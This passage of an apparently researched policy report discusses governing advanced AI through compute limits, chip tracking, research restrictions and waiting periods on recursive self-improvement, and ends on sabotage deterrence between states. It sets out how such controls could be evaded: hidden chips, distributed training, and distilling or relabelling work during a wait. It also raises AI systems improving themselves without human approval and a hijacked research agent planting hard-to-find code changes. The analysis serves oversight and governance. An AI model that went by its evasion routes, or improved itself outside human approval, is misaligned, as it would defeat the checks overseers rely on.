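| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval | 15 days | 6 hours | 34 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No more than this to retrain an existing model | 5 months | 2.3 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all larger runs | 4 years | 23 days | 2.3 days |

Small groups of chips are a minor problem as long as training methods stay the same. A hidden data centre is a much bigger problem, because 1,000 H100s could reach the ban's limit in under a month.

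### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips at monitored sites, ensuring that new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They compared eight detailed proposals and found that most of the attention goes to the first task, but they expect the third to fail first. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a known site and governments can close a chip factory, but neither measure helps with a site that nobody has found.

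Epoch AI has already used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always show which building it is in. Epoch AI searched only for the largest data centres and identified sites that hold 15% of the chips.

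Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. This result comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the result assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

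The treaty's limit of 16 is about 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably find. To enforce it, governments would need sales records, power bills, police work and informants. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be hard. It would be hardest where the government itself was cheating, because its own police would run the search.

The treaty would give a government suspected of cheating 24 hours to let inspectors into the site in question. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still have its satellites and spies, and a refusal would look suspicious, but a rule that excluded the suspected country from the vote would be stronger.

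If governments track every new chip, a hidden stock becomes less dangerous over time, because it can't grow and AI chips are usually replaced within a few years. The danger is greatest at the start, when a country could enter the agreement with chips it had secretly set aside.

### Checking what chips are doing

Finding a chip does not reveal what it is computing. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control chips, ranging from methods governments could use now to ones that are still speculative. The methods most needed for a treaty were among the least developed. They include meters on the chip that count calculations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that stops a forbidden run.

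Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. Software can use these records to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. A treaty would mainly need to catch customers who disguise their work, but nobody has systematically tested the software against them.

An on-chip meter would be harder to fool. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that falls with every calculation, and the chip stops working unless its owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another design, a separate processor in a sealed case checks everything that enters or leaves the chip. This processor would be easier to protect, but if it failed, nothing else would stop a forbidden run. The H100 already has counters, but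 they were made for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the work began in earnest at the end of 2026, most chips would not have them until 2032 at the earliest. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that the technology has to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and adds that it must withstand attacks by governments. Ansari sets a more modest goal, suggesting that, as with nuclear inspections, it may be enough that nobody can tamper with a device without leaving evidence.

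Until then, the treaty would rely on inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use, and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. Inspectors could also replace the cables between chips with slower ones. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slower cables would prevent most training but still allow finished models to run. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

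Tracking a chip's location is much closer to practical use. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to verify the location of advanced chips they export. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

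Its actions since then support Foster's account. Around the start of December, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A few days later, congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the package still has to pass, though it has passed every year for half a century.

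The bill may be weaker than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits, and gives it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that a smuggler can move chips before the auditors arrive unless audits are random or at very short notice.

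Even perfect location tracking would not show what a chip was being used for. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so a chip can be in its declared location and still be training a model for a company that isn't allowed to buy it. Tracking would help governments find and count chips under a treaty, but they would still need inspectors to check how people used them.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit

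Even if governments solved these problems and no run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, Finke points out that AI would keep improving, because developers can find better data and algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will do as much in three years as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP does today. That is more compute than GPT-4 is estimated to have used, and the developer would be using far better methods than OpenAI had in 2023.

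Threefold progress a year is a low estimate. Barnett cites a range from three to 60 times a year, and other estimates mentioned earlier in this report fall in between. Gundlach and colleagues found the lowest figure in the table, 1.5, for the pretraining of small models. The last column is for a group of 16 H100s, which the treaty would leave unmonitored and which can do about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

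| Yearly progress | Size of today's run that a 10²⁴ run would match after three years | Time until a year's work on 16 H100s matches a run of GPT-4's size today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.9 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.1 years |

At the slowest estimated rate of progress, governments could keep the same limit for a decade, but at the fastest, the limit would be useless within about a year. The highest estimates probably overstate the problem for small groups of chips, because many past advances helped mainly at large scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that a limit might also slow progress itself, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

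Governments could respond by lowering the limits. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Governments couldn't keep lowering the limits indefinitely, though. With threefold progress each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to track single chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

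Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. If another idea like that appeared during a halt, governments might have no time to adjust.

### What a limit on training misses

None of the limits now in law applies to inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are useful for identifying models that may be powerful, but don't govern what happens after training. Many models give better answers when they run for longer, so a developer can make a model more capable without doing any of the computation counted under the law.

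Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. So a group of chips small enough to escape the treaty's monitoring could just about hold one of the best open models.

Scher and colleagues accepted this in 2025 because they thought running the models of the time added little to the danger. That is less certain now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Barnett, one of the treaty's authors, warns that governments could not rely on a developer to delete a dangerous model, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. A few copies could run almost anywhere, though running thousands at once would still take a large data centre, which inspectors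 would probably be watching already.

Distributed training is the other main gap. Developers can divide the work among many small groups of chips in different places that exchange data over the internet. If a hundred groups of 16 H100s could do this with no loss of speed, they would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The treaty would forbid this, since chips that work together on one task count as a single group wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that the groups were connected.

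At present such a scheme would be somewhat slower, because the groups spend time waiting for one another's results. But companies and smaller teams keep publishing ways to reduce how much data the groups exchange. These advances would also make slow cables less effective at preventing training in monitored sites. Barnett suggests several responses, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored groups, lower limits on their size, and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious traffic. A skilled opponent might be able to disguise the traffic.

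### Restricting the research

Because of these gaps, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, though they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea". The research restrictions would cover more efficient training methods for general AI, distributed training, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which work to ban outright and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

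The treaty has four main ways to check that people obey:

- American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on similar ones, and would keep track of where they are employed.
- Auditors from both countries would work inside the organisations most likely to break the rules, such as former AI laboratories.
- Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad, and no employment contract could bind them to silence.
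- Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found a new method in the code, they would know that somebody had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government would find it hard to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The smaller numbers matter only if progress continues to depend on large teams with many chips.

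That may not hold. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Karpathy's Nanochat needed just eight chips, half the number the treaty would leave unmonitored. Barnett adds that governments might keep inspectors out of classified programmes, so rivals couldn't be sure that no forbidden work was going on there, even if none was.

The treaty would considerably restrict free inquiry, because it would forbid people to fund, teach or publish banned research, as well as to do it. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an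 article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI papers would affect far more people than the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons, and much of the AI knowledge is already public.

Officials would also struggle to define which research is banned. Google researchers developed the transformer to translate text, which seems to be the kind of specific use the treaty would still allow. Its value for general AI became clear only later. Officials might miss the next such idea if they kept the ban narrow, but to catch it they would have to supervise a lot of harmless work. Scher and colleagues favour a narrow ban that could be extended to other approaches to AI.

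The strongest argument for a research ban is that a limit on compute might last only a few years without one. Even a partial ban could help, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and a method that nobody can publish or get funding for will spread more slowly. If a ban slowed progress from a factor of three a year to a factor of 1.5, the time in the last column of the table above would rise from four years to 11.

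These measures assume that people do the research. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate the work. Officials can interview scientists, track their careers or offer witnesses asylum, but none of that would reveal an AI agent improving training methods on a few unregistered chips.

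## Limits on how much AI research AI may do

When AI agents do AI research, governments and companies have to limit the agents as well as the people. Some AI companies have promised to add safeguards or stop once their models can do a certain amount of this research. Anthropic's chief executive wants a law keeping each new model out of it for two or three months after training. Both approaches depend on measuring how much AI contributes to the research, which even the companies find difficult.

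### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. All three cover AI research. The table gives the lines from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

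| Company | Lower line | Upper line | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model helps every researcher as much as a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024 | The model fully automates AI research. The sign is either a superhuman research agent or several months of generational gains in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 | Lower: stronger security. Upper: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
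| Anthropic | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | "Dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of progress in one, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 | Lower: stronger security, and a written case that the model's own goals do not make it dangerous. Upper: stronger security still |
| Google DeepMind | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Tighter security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use as well as before release |

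A company that doubled its pace would reach Anthropic's upper line, but OpenAI's measure of speed requires a fivefold increase. OpenAI's measure would also give a late warning, because the faster pace must last for several months. If each new generation took four weeks, the company would have built at least three by then.

By early October 2026, none of the three companies had publicly declared that a model had crossed one of its lines for AI research. Anthropic came closest. It had rewritten its policy in February 2026, but in its August risk report it still considered whether AI had doubled the pace of its research. In the public version, it wrote that AI was speeding up the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was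 just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but spoke for herself, went further. She concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the "dramatic acceleration" line appeared to have been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a report on where the company stood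 against its policy, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice. But a company that interprets its own threshold can keep saying it is below that threshold for as long as the evidence is ambiguous. A better rule would require the safeguards once the range of plausible estimates includes the threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to apply them by August.

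### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a different kind of limit. The group, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They meant this to cover an AI that builds a new system at least as capable as itself.

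The companies' thresholds concern how much AI can do or how fast research is going, whereas the Beijing line concerns who is in charge. A laboratory could therefore keep to the Beijing line while moving extremely fast. If AI did all the research and a manager approved each new training run after reading a one-page summary, there would still be explicit human approval, and perhaps some human assistance. In late 2026 people at Anthropic still decided which models to train, so the company's doubled pace of research did not cross the Beijing line.

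Read literally, however, the Beijing line is stricter than any of the companies'. It would rule out systems that are able to improve themselves without permission, even if they never do. A developer would have to show that its model couldn't do this if it escaped or if somebody stole the weights. That becomes harder to show as models get better at AI research, and the only sure way to comply would be to stop making them better at it.

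Amodei has accepted part of the principle. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an article hostile to his proposals, reports that he called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for a company to let AI build the next model without people taking part. Companies are moving towards that point gradually, so a rule that applies only when human involvement reaches zero would come too late, and some way to measure the steps in between is needed.

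### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Anthropic's automation index sorts the company's AI research by how much of it Claude does. By this measure Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate work that resembles its own, and a newer model might rate the same task differently from an older one, which would make the trend unreliable. Outsiders could test for both problems by regrading a random sample of tasks by hand.

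Even an accurate share would not give the speed of research. Suppose that 26% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, now takes no time at all, and that people do the rest at their old pace. Research would then be faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

METR's estimate is higher. It found that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have made scores rise roughly 1.7 times as fast. If that and the 26% figure are both about right, much of the gain comes from Claude helping with work that people lead, which the 26% doesn't count. A law that capped the share of research led by AI would therefore leave a large part of AI's contribution to AI progress unrestricted.

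The METR estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the 95% confidence interval on the 1.9 was 1.5 to 2.8, and that after allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. But the acceleration could grow as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding because its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

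Staff estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls at Anthropic, users of the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. A threshold based on such polls would have been crossed long ago, while one based on published models might not have been crossed yet. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae.

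So outsiders need access to the company's records and the right to report what they find. METR had the access but only a partial right to report. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, since any method that speeds up Anthropic would also speed up its rivals. Giving the evidence to a government agency or a second evaluator, instead of the public, would reduce the problem.

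### From an option to pause to a speed limit

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have "the *option* to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most capable AI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that the company cited arms-control agreements on medium-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The leading laboratories would all have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed. Anthropic gave few other details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, saying Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before the call.

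Staff then took up the idea in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei adopted the phrase for his September essay. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. By 2026 models could deceive people and break into computers, so researchers could use extra time to study them. He wanted companies to spend that time on more reliable operations, alignment, better tests, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

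The essay's most concrete proposal was for each leading company to host embedded evaluators, an outside team with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Banks in some countries give government supervisors this kind of access. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a company kept its promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. According to NDTV Profit, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic immediately committed to this and had begun working with evaluators by the end of November.

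A company can delay a risky experiment until evaluators who visit every few months have left. It would find it much harder to hide a model from embedded evaluators who work alongside the dozens of researchers using it every day. If the arrangement is voluntary, however, the company chooses the evaluators and can end their access when their reports become inconvenient, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

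Amodei also suggested checkpoints. A model that reached a certain level of ability would have to show certain safety properties before the company developed or deployed it further. He preferred this to limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research, which he thought companies could evade more easily. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards, with governments granting narrow exemptions from antitrust law so that rivals could discuss safety. Cooperation with China and other authoritarian states would progress through four levels:

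1. Bans on especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons.
2. Required safety assessments before a model's release.
3. Limits on how far AI may improve itself.
4. Wider limits on the pace of development.

### The two essays of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compared this to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons.

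His other proposals would strengthen the law. Freedom Bunker lists a risk assessment before each frontier training run, disclosure of serious incidents, and mandatory tests by the government or a licensed outsider with the power to block a release. States could add stricter rules. Anthropic has already started some of these measures voluntarily, including risk assessments that a senior official must approve before a more powerful training run.

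Anthropic is also testing its own waiting period of only 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei describes it as an experiment that the company may lengthen, and argues that even a short wait prevents the company from immediately using a new model to develop its successor. The company can still use the model for safety research during the wait.

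Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. Its limits would apply to how capable an AI is, however fast the company had got there. To measure capability, OpenAI wants to combine other tests with perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next, then

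perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. The measure is hard to game by training for a particular exam, because a company can calculate it on any text. But it depends on how a model divides text into pieces. If a second model predicted the same text equally well in pieces twice as long, it would give each piece a probability of one in 64 and have a perplexity of 64. Laboratories would first have to agree on a common text and unit.

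InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The figures also leave out gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which account for much of the recent progress. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time, but it used internal code for the calculation, so outsiders can't verify the results.

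OpenAI's conditions for going beyond the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This is sensible, because a company that can't tell what its AI is doing can't check any other promise about it. The proposal would also address a danger that a waiting period doesn't, since a model could become too capable to control even if each generation came slowly. But Amodei's proposal is easier to test, because it gives a number of days, while OpenAI's gives no number for its limit.

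### What a waiting period does to the loop

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a new model generation, and each generation then speeds up research enough to cut the time for the next by 30%. The first five generations would take 120, 84, 59, 41 and 29 days, or 333 days in total. If the pattern continued, the total would never exceed 400 days, however many generations the company built.

If a 75-day wait followed each generation, and research on the next one stopped during the wait, the fifth model would be available for research after 708 days instead of 333. As the comparison with a control rod suggests, the wait would limit the company's pace however good its AI became. Each generation would take at least 75 days, so the company could complete at most about five a year.

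But a company could continue its research during the wait by using its previous model. After finishing the first new model on day 120, it would work at the old speed until day 195 and complete 63% of the second. It could then use the first model to do the rest in 32 days, compared with the 84 that model would need from scratch. By the fourth generation, the older models would be so fast that the company would finish its fourth model 16 days before it was allowed to use its third, so the waits would overlap.

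The table compares the two versions. In both, the days run until the company may use the fifth model in research.

| Wait after each generation | If research stops during the wait | If research continues with the older model | Delay in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 days | 333 days | None |
| 14 days | 403 days | 364 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 633 days | 459 days | 126 days |
| 75 days | 708 days | 488 days | 155 days |
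| 90 days | 783 days | 516 days | 183 days |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model of how AI research might accelerate. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The 126-day figure matches the table exactly by coincidence, but the delay is short for the same reason in both analyses. The best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one, so going without the new one for two months slows the company only a little.

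In September, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not do that. In the simple example above, a company would need to wait about 200 days after each generation to delay the fifth by one year. Their result depends on a particular model of the future, and the delay would be longer if the newest AI could do something essential that the older one could not. But that would be an exception to the steady improvement that both calculations assume.

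Some critics of Amodei's plan object more to how short its waits are than to its form. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first took Amodei to be suggesting slowing to 50, but thought 85 was closer once he saw that the wait was 14 days. In his view, the only safe course is to stop. Even if six more generations separated today's Claude from an AI beyond human control, which he calls an optimistic assumption, six 14-day waits would add up to less than three months.

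A waiting period could still be useful if it gave people time to examine each model before it helped to build others. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days), which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one. For this purpose, the rules for ending the wait matter more than its length. If the model can start work when the wait ends, whatever the evaluators have found, the wait only gives warning of a problem. The power to extend the wait is therefore the most important part of Amodei's proposal, and it works best if the company has to show that the model is safe before the wait can end.

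### Which models would have to wait

Anthropic's trial covers each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities, but a law would need to define more exactly which models it covers. Companies can improve an existing model by retraining it every week, or by giving it better tools and more computing time for each task. If every small improvement started a new wait, a company that updated its model weekly could never use the latest version. If small improvements were exempt, the company could make a large improvement through a series of small ones. The law could instead be based on the total gain since the last model that passed a review, but available tests are too imprecise to measure small gains reliably.

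A company could also get around the rule by taking larger steps. Under a stricter law that actually stopped research during each 75-day wait, the company in the example could aim for two generations' worth of progress before each of its first two waits. It would work more slowly without the intermediate models, but it would have three waits instead of five and reach the fifth generation in 611 days instead of 708. Evaluators would see fewer models, each much more capable than the last, and a dangerous ability could appear with less warning. The rule could reduce the incentive to do this by requiring a longer wait after a larger gain.

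During the wait, a company could also train an older model on the new model's answers, as rivals do when they distill American models, and then use the older model for research. The ban would have to cover this, as well as any data, code and research plans the new model produced.

The exemption for safety work makes such cases harder to judge. Researchers need the exemption because they can't study a new model without running it. It would also give safety teams a head start with the best tools, the opposite of what normally happens in a race. But much safety work also speeds up AI development. If a new model repairs a fault in the company's computing cluster, the repair may keep thieves out and also let the next training run finish sooner. Better ways to make a model follow instructions make it both safer and more useful as a research assistant. A company with two months to wait would have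 a strong reason to describe its most useful projects as safety work, and an embedded evaluator would have to decide which descriptions were honest.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton suggests allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own AI research, which would avoid some of these questions. He calculated from a chart in METR's report that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was about five points ahead of its best public one on the company's index. His rule would remove that advantage and let outsiders see the tools driving progress. He accepts that it would not slow AI enough by itself, but thinks it would leave the companies' revenue and the American lead over China largely intact.

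This rule would sometimes be stricter than Amodei's. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and the public got a model of the same class only about two months later. Under Brinton's rule, the company could not have used Mythos Preview in its own research while withholding it. But the rule would also give a company eager to start on its next model a new reason to release the current one early. Release would also let foreign rivals distill the model. Brinton's rule would therefore need independent safety tests before release, which Amodei's legislation would provide.

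### Rivals who do not wait

A wait imposed by law would affect American companies about equally, which makes it easier for each of them to accept than a voluntary one. Anthropic's 14-day trial doesn't have that advantage. If Gould and Bostock are right that it would delay Anthropic by 37 days over the whole run-up to superintelligence, the company would be giving up about 40% of a three-month lead, with no assurance that OpenAI or Google would do the same. Google shows no sign of doing so. One of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", and it released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

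Chinese companies could also continue their research, because an American law could not bind them. If their pace did not change, a 126-day delay would use up more than half of a seven-month American lead. The actual loss would be smaller, since they would have fewer American advances to copy, but repeated extensions of the delay could eventually use up the rest. Lifland concludes that a domestic slowdown should serve mainly to start negotiations. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard for an international agreement. He would restart research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

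That sequence is riskier than a waiting period if China uses the pause to catch up. But if solving the safety problem takes as many years as Lifland thinks, any waiting period short enough to preserve the American lead would be too short.

### Whether the rules would protect the companies that proposed them

Critics in the industry suspect that Anthropic wants to hold back its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure. He objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He added that when only companies with large legal teams can meet the rules, those companies end up writing them. Zuckerberg had made a similar complaint in September, saying that laboratories should police themselves without forming a cartel. Freedom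 Bunker also quotes a user who accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule and presenting the delay as restraint.

There is some evidence for these suspicions. Anthropic sold shares to the public 11 days before the essay appeared, and it had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it delayed training by more than a month to protect its model weights. A newly public company benefits from looking careful. But the same facts fit Amodei's account. Someone sincerely worried about theft would also delay training and later recommend that others do the same, and the rule could be a good one whatever the motive.

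How Congress defines the frontier would largely determine which companies the rule favours. If a model has to wait only when it is more capable than any other company's, the leader waits while followers catch up, which would hurt Anthropic as one of the leaders. If each company has to wait whenever it improves on its own best model, followers wait too, and the current ranking is more likely to last. Critics should worry about this second version, but it would also be safer, because a company in third place can still build a model that helps to design a dangerous successor.

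Le Pogam's point about the regulator is harder to answer. An agency with the power to extend a wait could delay one company for political reasons and clear another's model too quickly. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would limit such abuse, but they would also give a company more chances to get an unsafe model approved. Congress could protect small developers more easily, by applying the rule only to companies whose models are close to the best. That would exempt nearly every developer that can't afford lawyers to handle the process.

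### What companies would have to report

None of these rules can work while outsiders know so little about AI's part in the research. For RAND, Sarma and colleagues looked for policies that would hold up whether self-improvement comes quickly or slowly. They identify three things that neither the laboratories nor the leading chip companies systematically report: how much of the research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI produced.

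The first would show whether a company was approaching a threshold like those in the frameworks. The second is the most useful for checking a waiting period, because a company's computers can record which model started each experiment, and an evaluator could compare those records with the date each model finished training. The third is the hardest to measure, since people and AI often develop an idea together, but it bears most directly on whether improvements in AI are leading to further improvements. Companies could report all three to a regulator in confidence, so the fear of helping competitors is a weak reason to withhold them.

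Sarma and colleagues also consider AI research agents a security problem today. These agents have the same kind of access to a laboratory's code, data and models as a trusted employee. Someone who secretly took control of one could make small changes that influenced later systems, and these might be hard to find among the large amount of code AI now writes. A waiting period would not prevent this, because the older models that continue the research have the same access. Limiting what each agent may change, and having a person or a separate system check the important changes, would protect against it whether or not anyone slowed the self-improvement loop.

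## What would make rival states keep to a limit

A government can fine or imprison people who break a limit on AI research, but no court can do that to the United States or China. Each country will keep to a limit only if breaking it looks worse. Breaking it could look worse if rivals threaten to sabotage any state that tries to build superintelligence first, or if governments come to fear superintelligence itself and treat anyone who tries to build it as a threat to their survival.

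### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called the first idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even if the other attacked first. The argument has four steps:

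1. A state's bid for dominance through AI threatens its rivals. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dictate to the rest.
2. Rivals can see the bid coming.
3. They can disable the project before it finishes.
4. Every state knows this, so none makes the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position without a treaty. They describe an escalating series of possible attacks, from the mildest to the most dangerous.

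| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking its staff's phones |
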